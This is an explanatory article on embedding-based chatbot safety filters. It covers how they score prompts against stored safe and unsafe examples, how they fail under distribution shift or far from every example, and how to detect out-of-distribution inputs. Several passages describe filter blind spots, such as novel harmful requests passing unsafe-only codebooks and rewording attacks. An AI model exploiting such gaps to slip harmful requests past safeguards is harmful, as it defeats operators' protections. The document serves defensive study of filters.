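# Distribution shift in anchor-based safety systems: inputs far from every reference example

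## How safety systems use reference examples, and what it means to be far from all of them

A company that runs a chatbot usually puts a filter in front of the language model. The filter either blocks each prompt or lets it through. Some filters are guard models, which are classifiers trained to label prompts, responses or conversations as safe or unsafe. Others store labelled example texts and classify a new prompt by how closely it resembles them. Each stored example, or the centre of a group of examples, is an anchor, and the anchors together form the reference set. "Anchor-based" is an umbrella term for these filters. Their builders use the terms "prototypes", "codebooks" or "retrieval libraries", depending on the design.

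Sooner or later someone types a prompt that resembles nothing in the store, and the filter still has to return a verdict.

### A prompt's way through the filter

Suppose a customer asks a cleaning-products shop's chatbot, "Can I use bleach on a wooden floor?" An encoder, which is a neural network trained for the purpose, turns the question into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with sentences of similar meaning close together. The filter compares that position with the positions of its anchors, reduces the comparison to a single score, and blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold.

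*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does little more than this. Its reference set holds 13,811 English jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training. The encoder turns each text into 1,024 numbers, and the filter scores the text by its similarity to the nearest anchor. In the simplest configuration, it blocks any text that scores 0.66 or more. The bleach question doesn't resemble any jailbreak, so the filter passes it to the chatbot. For the same reason, it also passes any harmful request of a kind missing from the reference set.

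That filter stores only unsafe anchors. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearest-neighbour anchor bank with both safe and unsafe anchors. It groups large collections of safe and unsafe texts into clusters and keeps the cluster centres as anchors. For each new prompt, it finds the ten nearest safe anchors and the ten nearest unsafe anchors, then scores the prompt by which group is closer.

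A class-prototype filter stores even less, keeping only one average per class. The filter in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate encoder because it uses the internal representations a language model already forms when it processes a prompt. It averages these separately for safe and harmful prompts at several layers, then classifies a new prompt by its distance to the averages. About 1,000 labelled examples are enough for competitive results.

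In the retrieval design, the anchors influence the classification but do not determine it. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) retrieves the two safe and two unsafe examples nearest to the input and puts them into the prompt of a fine-tuned language model, which then classifies the input.

Finally, a reference set doesn't need unsafe examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collect about 40,000 ordinary, helpful prompts and flag any input that is too far from them. This is appealing because nobody has to predict new attacks.

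The coverage of a reference set is the region of embedding space in which at least one anchor is close enough for the comparison to be informative. A prompt outside this region is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. An OOD detector is a rule that scores how unlike the reference data a prompt is, whether or not the prompt is harmful. An unsafe-only codebook lets OOD prompts through, while a safe-only set flags them. A system can also fall back on a global prior, which is any estimate computed from all the reference data pooled together and used in place of missing local evidence, such as the overall share of unsafe prompts.

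### Telling whether the filter works

Alanova and colleagues tested their filter on prompts from the same dataset that had supplied the codebook. With the threshold set so that the filter wrongly blocked at most 1% of safe prompts, it caught 25.6% of the unsafe English ones. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them unsafe, and the filter performs exactly at those rates:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
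|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 256 | 744 | 1,000 |
| Safe prompts | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags, here 256 out of 1,000. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe prompts that it flags, here 90 out of 9,000. Each of these measures uses one row of the table, so neither depends on how common unsafe prompts are. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, here 256 out of 346, or 74%. It uses both rows, so it changes with how common unsafe prompts are. If only 100 of the 10,000 prompts were unsafe, the same filter at the same threshold would flag about 26 of them and 99 safe ones, and precision would drop to about 21%.

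AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a more dangerous score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. On this test the filter's AUROC was 0.829, which seems high given that its recall was only one in four. The two figures differ because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would block half the shop's customers, while the recall figure describes the narrow range in which a business could actually run the filter. Ganguly and colleagues therefore also report the FPR at 95% recall, which is the share of safe prompts the filter flags when it is set to catch 95 of every 100 harmful ones.

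Adding anchors does not remove the trade-off between recall and false positives, because each unsafe anchor that covers new attacks also leaves some innocent prompts closer to an unsafe anchor. When Alanova and colleagues went from a quarter of their codebook to all of it, evidently at a much looser threshold, recall on English prompts rose from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate rose from 63% to 80%.

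### Three ways the inputs can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or calibrated on and those it now receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the broadest definition, which counts any change in the joint probability of inputs x and labels y. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), the shift can come from a change in p(x), p(y | x), or both, and these changes affect a set of anchors quite differently.

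In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the shop opens a branch in Kenya and customers start writing in Swahili. A question about bleach is as harmless in Swahili as in English, but an English reference set may contain nothing close to it. This is the kind of shift that can move inputs out of coverage, though it doesn't always. If customers just ask more about floors and less about ovens, p(x) has shifted but every prompt still has its anchors nearby.

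In prior probability shift, also known as label shift, the proportions of safe and unsafe inputs, p(y), change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose someone on a forum dares readers to trick a shop's bot, and they all paste in jailbreaks that have circulated for years, raising the unsafe share of the traffic from 2% to 10%. None of these prompts is far from the anchors, but a prompt with a given resemblance to them is now more likely to be unsafe. For example, if a phrase is 20 times as common in unsafe prompts as in safe ones, then by Bayes' theorem the odds that a prompt containing it is unsafe are 20 × 0.02/0.98 before the dare, a probability of 29%, and 20 × 0.10/0.90 after it, a probability of 69%, even though the prompt's embedding is the same. *Shift Happens* treats adjusting for the new proportions as a standard remedy, provided one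 knows them.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), changes. If the shop's lawyers decide that the bot may no longer give first-aid advice about swallowed detergent, customers still ask the same questions, and the nearest anchor is as close as before, but its label is now wrong. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a chest X-ray pattern that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 may be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

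Content moderation rules change routinely, and the changes can be large. In the 50,000-post dataset behind *Case as Judge* (2026), a policy change gives 10,000 posts a new label. When Pinterest updates its guidelines, experts relabel the existing reference items, which shows how many labels change and in which direction before anyone changes the enforcement systems (*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026). Models do not adapt to new rules automatically. In the image tests of *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), existing guardrails often recognised risky content but still failed to apply the changed policy reliably.

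*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any system that learns from data, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. That seems right, and in anchor-based systems no measure of distance will detect it, because the correct labels change while the inputs stay as close to the anchors as before. Fixing it is comparatively easy, though, because an operator can edit the labels of stored examples without retraining anything. *Case as Judge* builds its moderation system around that possibility.

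### One odd prompt, or different traffic

A single prompt can be far from the anchors without any distribution shift, which is a property of the whole stream of prompts. The stream can also shift without any prompt being far from the anchors.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests a monitor that compares a safety classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a window of 100, one prompt can move that gap by at most 0.01, however bizarre it is, so the monitor is unsuited to catching a lone Swahili question. But the wave of old jailbreaks could well set it off, even though each one is very close to an anchor. Leong acknowledges that the shifted text in the experiments is mostly harmful and the reference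 text benign, so an alarm can reflect a new mix of safe and unsafe text as well as new wording.

Monitoring the input stream is still useful because filters fail silently. A filter depends on future inputs resembling those from the calibration period. In Leong's example, if its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, no error message appears, because the correct labels that would reveal the mistakes typically don't arrive in real time.

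Ganguly and colleagues point out that deciding about each prompt separately is harder than testing whether two whole samples differ. A filter has only one prompt to go on, so it can't pool many weak signs of difference the way a test of two samples can.

### Far is not the same as harmful

An input's distance from the anchors depends on how the encoder represents its topic and wording. This distance does not measure harm, which depends on what the person wants and what the answer would enable.

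A harmless prompt can be very far from the reference examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open guard model, describes an early version whose developers had translated only the harmful half of their training data into other languages. The model flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe, with almost complete confidence, after training on plenty of Chinese text, all of it harmful. The model was a trained classifier, not an anchor-based filter, but a filter with both safe and unsafe anchors and the same gap would probably make the same mistake, because its nearest safe anchors would be in English and its Chinese anchors would all be unsafe.

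A harmful prompt can be very close to a safe anchor. "Which cleaning products must I never mix?" belongs in the shop's safe anchors, but "Which cleaning products should I mix to make someone ill?" shares its topic and most of its words. *HaloGuard 1.0* generates 155,769 benign twins of harmful prompts, which keep the subject and, where possible, the vocabulary but change the intent. It also separates two kinds of false alarm. Boundary false positives occur on safe prompts that are close to a harmful one, while baseline false positives occur on ordinary prompts that are close to nothing harmful and have distribution shift among their causes. The paper uses different training data to reduce each kind.

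XSTest, a benchmark that sets safe prompts with alarming words beside unsafe ones, shows how badly near neighbours hurt a geometric filter. The anchor bank of Li and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.96 on toxic chat messages but only 0.625 on XSTest, where WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, reached 0.98. Adding anchors did not help. The bank's XSTest score fell from 0.731 with 30 anchors to 0.625 with 300, though the margin of error was wide. Li and colleagues conclude that purely geometric inference cannot make distinctions of this kind.

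That conclusion may be too general. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also classify by distance, and on XSTest they report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 92 to 97 out of 100 across four models. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that much depends on which model's representations are used to measure distance. Two prompts that a small general-purpose encoder places close together may be far apart in the internal representations of a safety-trained large language model.

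Ganguly and colleagues go furthest in treating distance as a sign of harm. They argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language to work. Their own results are mixed. The filter does very well on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions (AUROC of about 0.96), but poorly on the unsafe prompts of XSTest (0.58 to 0.68, depending on the variant). Neither it nor any other method they tried did better than chance on pairs of better and worse chatbot replies whose embeddings were almost identical. However, the filter did detect harmful requests disguised as a student's innocent questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, so a disguise that might fool a human reader does not always bring a prompt near the safe anchors.

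The filter's AUROC was 0.99 on OffensEval, a collection of tweets, but the safe examples in that comparison were instructions to an AI assistant, so a filter could score well just by telling tweets from instructions. OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, is a harder test of whether distance tracks harm. The better-ranking variant still reached an AUROC of 0.93 there, though at 95% recall it flagged about a quarter of the safe prompts.

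## What the score says when no anchor is near

Suppose a customer of the cleaning-products shop pastes a knitting pattern into the chat, and nothing in the reference set is about knitting. A k-nearest-neighbour rule labels an input by a vote among the k anchors closest to it, and there are always k closest anchors, however far away they are. If k is 10 and nine of the ten happen to be unsafe, the filter outputs a 90% chance of harm, just as it would for a prompt in the middle of a cluster of known attacks.

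Giving closer neighbours a larger vote usually doesn't solve the problem. The common scheme divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1. If the weights are exp(−d), where d is the distance, two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 get 73% and 27% of the vote. Neighbours at distances 11 and 12 get the same split, because both weights shrink by a factor of exp(−10), which cancels in the division. The split depends only on how much closer one anchor is than the other, however far away both are.

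### The same score from near and from far

The anchor bank of Li and colleagues has this property. From the k nearest anchors in each of its two banks, the filter computes a quantity U, the potential:

U = −τ log( mean of exp((cosine − 1)/τ) over the k nearest anchors )

The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant τ controls how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance. Li and colleagues use k = 10 and τ = 0.05, so an anchor with a cosine 0.05 higher counts 2.7 times as much. U is roughly a distance to the bank. It is 0 if all ten anchors coincide with the input, and it grows as they get farther away. The score is U for the unsafe bank minus U for the safe bank, so a negative score means that the unsafe anchors are closer. The filter compares this score with a threshold that its developers choose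 using a held-out 15% of the training data.

The arithmetic is easy when all ten anchors in a bank have the same cosine with the input. The mean of ten equal terms is just that term, the logarithm undoes the exponential, and U = 1 − cosine. Here are two made-up inputs:

| | Near input | Far input |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the ten nearest unsafe anchors | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with the ten nearest safe anchors | 0.80 | 0.20 |
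| U, unsafe bank | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| U, safe bank | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Score | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Li and colleagues use the score only for ranking and thresholding, but it can also be read as odds. For each class, the mean inside the logarithm estimates, up to a constant, how densely that class's anchors lie around the input. Dividing the unsafe density by the safe one gives exp(0.10/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4. If safe and unsafe prompts are equally common, this reading gives both the near input and the far one 7.4 to 1 odds of being unsafe, a probability of 88%.

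The mean unsafe density is 0.135 for the near input and 0.00000083 for the far one, about 160,000 times smaller. This drop is evidence that the far input resembles nothing in the store, but the subtraction removes this evidence from the score. The published rule has no separate check for inputs that are far from both banks.

The figure of 88% also depends heavily on τ, and the ranking results give little basis for choosing τ. When Li and colleagues varied τ from 0.01 to 1 and k from 5 to 50, the AUROC on toxic chat messages stayed between 0.947 and 0.959. But a gap of 0.10 means odds of 22,000 to 1 at τ = 0.01 and 1.1 to 1 at τ = 1. An operator who wants probabilities therefore has to fit them to labelled data, and has no reason to expect the fit to hold in regions where there was no data.

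Some inputs far from every anchor get an uncertain score. An input at right angles to every anchor has U = 1 for both banks and a score of 0, which means even odds. A prompt with a cosine of 0.90 to both banks also scores 0, but because it has many close anchors that support opposite verdicts. A person might want to collect new examples for the first input and look closely at the wording of the second. The filter treats them alike, and whether it blocks or passes them depends on which side of the threshold 0 falls.

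HoloAegis includes a drift alarm, but it measures change within a conversation rather than distance from the anchors. It compares a fast-moving average of the conversation's embeddings with a slow-moving one and goes off when they diverge. That may catch a conversation that moves from cleaning tips to poison. A conversation entirely about knitting produces two nearly identical averages, so it is unlikely to set off the alarm, however far it is from the anchors.

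A method that compares inputs with stored examples need not behave this way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a radial basis function (RBF) network has low confidence far from its data. Like HoloAegis, an RBF network adds up terms, one for each stored example, that fade exponentially with squared distance. (For HoloAegis this holds when embeddings have length 1, because 1 − cosine is then half the squared distance.) The RBF network puts a trained weight on each term and feeds the sums into the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, without taking logarithms first as HoloAegis does. Far from all the examples, every sum is close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

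An RBF network that used the example's twenty anchors, each with a weight of 2 for its own class, would give the near input a 91% chance of being unsafe and the far input a 50% chance. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also gives a distance beyond which the probability must be close to 50%. With these weights, any input whose closest anchor has a cosine below about 0.62 gets a probability between 49% and 51%. The output at least reflects how much evidence there is, though whether an even split is a sensible default depends on the priors.

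### A safe average does not point away from harm

A filter with only safe anchors also keeps the absolute distance in its score. The simplest one averages the embeddings of known-safe texts and scores each new text by its cosine similarity to that average. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that this score can fail completely and even rank unsafe texts as safer than safe ones.

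Each embedding has length 1, but the average of many is shorter because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel. The more tightly a class clusters, the longer its average. Suppose the filter scores texts by their cosine with some axis, and safe texts score 0.6 on average. If unsafe texts average 0.4, the filter is right more often than not. But if they cluster more tightly and average 0.8, they score higher than safe texts on average, and the filter tends to rate them as safer.

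The safe data are identical in these two cases, so the operator cannot use safe data to tell which case applies, however much they collect. Kadadekar constructs both cases for any safe average with a length strictly between 0 and 1 by placing the unsafe texts at the two ends of the axis and varying the proportions. With 70% at the positive end and 30% at the negative end, the unsafe average is 0.4. With 90% and 10%, it is 0.8.

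Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one removes the ambiguity. Safe texts then score higher along the resulting direction, on average, by the squared distance between the two averages, which can't be negative and is 0.04 in both cases of the example. This guarantees the right orientation, but the ranking can still be poor because the two classes can overlap heavily.

Kadadekar tested the safe average with four encoders on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of chatbot responses with human safety labels. The comparisons used prompts or response pairs that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, so a method could not score well just by recognising dangerous topics.

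| Method | AUROC on human-labelled responses |
|---|---|
| Cosine with the safe average | 0.457–0.545 |
| Direction from unsafe average to safe average | 0.588–0.738 |

The safe average did about as well as chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, response length alone scored 0.595, higher than the safe average with every encoder. The second row shows that the same embeddings contained some information about safety, but not enough for a usable filter. With the threshold set on validation data to catch 95% of the unsafe PKU-SafeRLHF responses, the safe average wrongly flagged 94% to 96% of the safe ones, and the safe-minus-unsafe direction flagged 74% to 85%. On BeaverTails, the two methods did about equally badly.

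The ranking can reverse in practice. Safe and unsafe answers to the same question share most of their content, so their averages point in nearly the same direction, and a small difference in how tightly each class clusters can decide the order. On Aegis 2.0, a third collection, the safe average ranked the responses backwards with all four encoders (0.358 to 0.405). That result deserves less weight because a jury of language models supplied the labels and the prompts were not matched. Kadadekar advises against flipping the sign, since the sign that works differs between collections and an operator could choose it only after seeing labelled unsafe examples.

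Labelled unsafe examples are hard to do without. An operator could subtract the average of unlabelled traffic instead of the unsafe average. This gives the same direction in expectation, but the signal is proportional to the share of traffic that is unsafe. When Kadadekar used an unlabelled sample that was 5% unsafe, the AUROC on the human-labelled collections fell to between 0.481 and 0.533. The same number of unsafe responses with labels, 105 for BeaverTails and 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 0.571 to 0.693. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would probably gain more from a small labelled set than from a large unlabelled log.

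Kadadekar stresses that the result is narrow. It applies to cosine similarity with a single mean, not to methods that estimate the density of safe examples or their support, the region in which they occur. So it does not refute the safe-only filter of Ganguly and colleagues, which does not reduce its safe prompts to one average. The experiments also scored English responses, not prompts. But a published detector for sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, does use the single-mean score as one of its two signals. In that detector's tests, the triggered responses were about different topics from the safe ones, which made them much easier to detect.

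Adding an unsafe reference doesn't solve the coverage problem either. A filter that subtracts an input's cosine with the unsafe average from its cosine with the safe average is in effect HoloAegis with one anchor per bank. Like HoloAegis, it gives the same score, 0.10, to an input with cosines of 0.90 (safe) and 0.80 (unsafe) as to one with cosines of 0.30 and 0.20.

### How trained networks behave far from their data

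Guard models have no anchors, so this arithmetic does not apply to them. Research on neural networks in general has produced two seemingly contradictory findings on whether training makes models cautious about unfamiliar inputs.

The main theorem of Hein and colleagues gives the pessimistic answer that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 1. ReLUs are units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs change linearly with the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers moves outward in a straight line and eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, for almost any input, the lead of the highest output over the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, and the softmax turns that growing lead into a probability that approaches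 1. If there are two classes and the lead is half the multiplier, a multiplier of 2 gives 73% confidence and a multiplier of 20 gives 99.995%.

The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. In practice, the multipliers can be modest. Hein and colleagues started from images of random noise and found that a network trained on handwritten digits reached 99.9% confidence at a median multiplier of 1.5. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the median was 8.1.

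Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they trained networks on eight datasets and found that, as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this guess is the proportion of each label in the training data, so the output of a safety classifier whose training set was 30% unsafe would drift towards predicting a 30% chance of harm.

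In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a trained layer responds strongly to only the few directions that its training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input produces internal features that partly miss those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, it closely matched the best constant guess. They also prove a version of the shrinking for a simplified class of networks.

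These findings are compatible because they concern different ways of moving away from the data. Hein and colleagues make the input vector longer without limit, which makes the features grow. The other study mostly used blurred or noisy pictures, sketches of familiar objects, and photographs of unfamiliar varieties, all with pixel values in the normal range. These inputs tended to make the features shrink. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

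The papers' findings on ordinary unfamiliar inputs also differ less than the titles suggest, since confidence can fall a good deal and still be high. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other kinds of object. Confidence moved towards the constant, as the optimistic account predicts. But every answer on the unfamiliar images was wrong, and an even guess among ten classes would have had a confidence of 10%. A filter compares the level of confidence with a threshold, so the level matters more than the trend.

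Training a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs has so far worked for only some kinds of input. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, adjusted them to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised it for that confidence. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 83% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 76%.

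It is less clear how much of this applies to text. A prompt can't be multiplied by 20, and many language models contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's internal values to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. If a network has no such step, the output grows without limit for some training sets. Small networks behaved the same way in their experiments.

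A bounded output can still be confident. In a two-class classifier, a logit lead of 10 is bounded but amounts to 99.995% confidence. The theory of Ziomek and colleagues also concerns predicting quantities under squared-error loss, not class probabilities. They note that a stable extrapolation need not be correct, and they do not claim that normalisation solves the problem.

The 2023 study provides little direct evidence on text, since only one of its eight datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, was textual. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. This choice probably exaggerates the drift towards the constant, since classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

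The known exceptions are also a problem for a safety filter. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool the classifier, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. An attacker who keeps rewording a prompt until the filter passes it may well have a similar effect. In another case, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise. They guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input can still contain a feature that the network responds to strongly, and a guard model might respond the same way to a harmless text full of alarming words.

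Guard models made by fine-tuning a language model may have a different constant. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They called a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C, rather than to the mix of letters in the training data as a whole.

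The experiment closest to a guard model had the language model judge whether an answer was true or false. The familiar training examples were half true and half false. When all the unfamiliar ones were true, the model drifted towards "true" on unfamiliar test questions, and when they were all false, it drifted towards "false". If guard models behave the same way, which the paper did not test, a balanced training set would not guarantee unbiased verdicts on unfamiliar inputs. If a developer translated only the harmful examples into a language that the base model handles badly, the guard model could default to "unsafe" for anything in that language. The early HaloGuard model looks like a case of this, but its training data contained so much harmful Chinese text that it may instead have learned to treat Chinese as a sign of harm.

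## Measuring whether an input lies outside the reference set

A filter whose score discards the absolute distance between an input and the reference examples needs a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to measure it. To build one, the operator chooses a representation in which to compare texts, a distance measure, and a threshold beyond which an input counts as outside the reference set, then tests the detector on inputs that were not used to make those choices.

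### Choosing the representation

A distance can only reflect differences that the representation keeps. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector's AUROC for ranking dogs as more distant than the three familiar classes was 0.537. Training had not rewarded the network for distinguishing dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily.

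There is reason to be wary of encoders fine-tuned on a narrow task. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-trained language models sorted texts into clean clusters by domain, and fine-tuning broke up those clusters and left gaps where unfamiliar texts could fall. Safety training may still help with near neighbours, though, as the XSTest results suggested. An operator can use one representation for the verdict and another for the distance, but must then compute two embeddings per prompt.

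### Choosing the distance

The simplest measure is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest anchor. Using the tenth nearest instead of the first protects against stray anchors. If someone stored a knitting pattern by mistake, every later knitting pattern has one close neighbour, but its tenth neighbour is still far away.

When embeddings have length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2(1 − cosine)). The two made-up inputs that HoloAegis scored the same had cosines of 0.90 and 0.30 with their ten nearest anchors. Their distances to the tenth-nearest anchor are 0.45 and 1.18, so this measure separates them easily. The operator has to remove duplicates first, because a prompt stored ten times has a tenth-neighbour distance of zero even if no other anchor is near it.

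**Mahalanobis distance** takes into account that embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. For an input with embedding z, it is the square root of

D² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average embedding of group c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference embeddings vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Suppose there are only two directions, which vary independently with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.05. An input 0.30 from the centre along the first direction has D = 1, which is quite ordinary. An input 0.30 away along the second has D = 6, which is extreme, although a ruler would give the same distance for both.

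The correction can help a lot. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for plain distance from the average. But the gain isn't dependable. In the same paper, a closely related baseline, a Gaussian mixture with eight centres and a shared covariance matrix, scored only 0.62 to 0.73 on six toxicity benchmarks.

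Estimating Σ also takes a lot of data. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, Σ has 524,800 distinct entries, and if there are fewer anchors than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse. A shop with 500 anchors would have to simplify Σ, for example by keeping only the diagonal, which ignores how dimensions vary together.

**Perplexity** needs no anchors. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

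perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. Perplexity is therefore good at catching strings of gibberish, which some automated attacks append to a prompt. But it compares the prompt with the language model's training data, which is much broader than the shop's reference set. A fluent essay on knitting would have low perplexity and still be far from every anchor.

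Li, Lu and colleagues point out a deeper problem with using likelihood this way. The probability that an input came from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere)/p(x | familiar), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −3 a very low likelihood, which makes it look suspicious, although a foreign source is even less likely to produce it. Ranking values by their likelihood under this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, even though that ranking corresponds to an absurd model of the familiar data.

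**Kernel affinity** lets each anchor contribute a degree of membership. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a version for aviation, where the anchors are recorded flight conditions and the aim is to mark out the conditions in which an AI system may operate. Anchor x_i contributes

α_i(x) = exp( −½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i) )

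which is 1 at the anchor and fades towards 0 with the Mahalanobis distance from it. The matrix Σ_i sets the kernel's width, or how far the anchor's influence reaches. The total affinity is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and the system accepts x as a known condition if α(x) is at or above a threshold.

A point with no close anchor can still be accepted, because small contributions from many distant anchors add up. Two anchors that contribute 0.40 each give a total of 0.64, and so do twenty that contribute 0.05 each. In a simulation with a known boundary and a threshold of 0.5, Christensen and colleagues measured how far the accepted region extended past the boundary. With fixed kernel widths, this distance grew from 1.03 to 3.43 units as they added anchors.

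To reduce the spill, Christensen and colleagues tie the kernel widths to the spacing of the anchors. The largest width is the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, multiplied by √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels. As N increases, the spacing shrinks faster than √(ln N) grows, so the kernels narrow. With these widths, the spill fell to 0.10. They also prove that the accepted region converges to the true one in volume if the anchors are drawn independently and uniformly from a region of at least two dimensions.

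The k-th-neighbour distance has this problem to a lesser degree. Adding anchors can enlarge the region it accepts, but that region never extends more than the threshold distance beyond the outermost anchor, because the measure doesn't sum weak contributions from many anchors. It also ranked inputs about as well as kernel affinity on four two-dimensional test regions with 1,000 anchors each. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.970 to 0.991 for the fifth-neighbour distance and 0.970 to 0.992 for kernel affinity. These tests used simple simulated data rather than text, but they suggest that an operator should start with the neighbour distance and adopt something more elaborate only if it does better on the operator's own data.

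### Setting the threshold

No distance is large in itself, so the threshold has to come from ordinary inputs. Suppose the shop sets aside 999 ordinary prompts that are not among its anchors and computes the distance of each one. For a new prompt it then calculates

p = (1 + number of the 999 that are at least as distant) / 1000

and flags the prompt if p is 0.01 or less. If 412 of the 999 are at least as distant as a question about bleach, its p is 0.413 and it passes. If only two are as distant as a knitting pattern, its p is 0.003 and the detector flags it.

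This procedure is a form of conformal prediction, and its guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 999 prompts and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under that assumption, the new prompt is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in a ranking by distance, so its chance of being among the ten most distant is 10 in 1,000. Ties can only lower that chance. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the encoder.

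If the detector flags 1% of ordinary prompts, a million of them a day produce about 10,000 flags, and reviewing each for a minute would take 167 hours. Lowering the cut-off to 0.001 reduces the number of flags to about 1,000 a day, but that is as strict as 999 calibration prompts allow, because p can't be smaller than 0.001.

The figure of 10,000 is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 999 prompts, the long-run rate is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 5,000 to 17,000 flags a day. With 99,999 prompts, it would usually be between 0.94% and 1.06%. Christensen and colleagues set their affinity threshold by an equivalent rule. In their simulations, with a target of 1%, the threshold wrongly excluded between 0.63% and 1.10% of familiar conditions.

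Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. If the calibration prompts are also anchors, each one is its own nearest neighbour, so the calibration distances are too short and the detector flags far too many inputs. Repeated records should be removed from the anchors but kept in the calibration set, as Christensen and colleagues do, because future inputs will also contain repeats.

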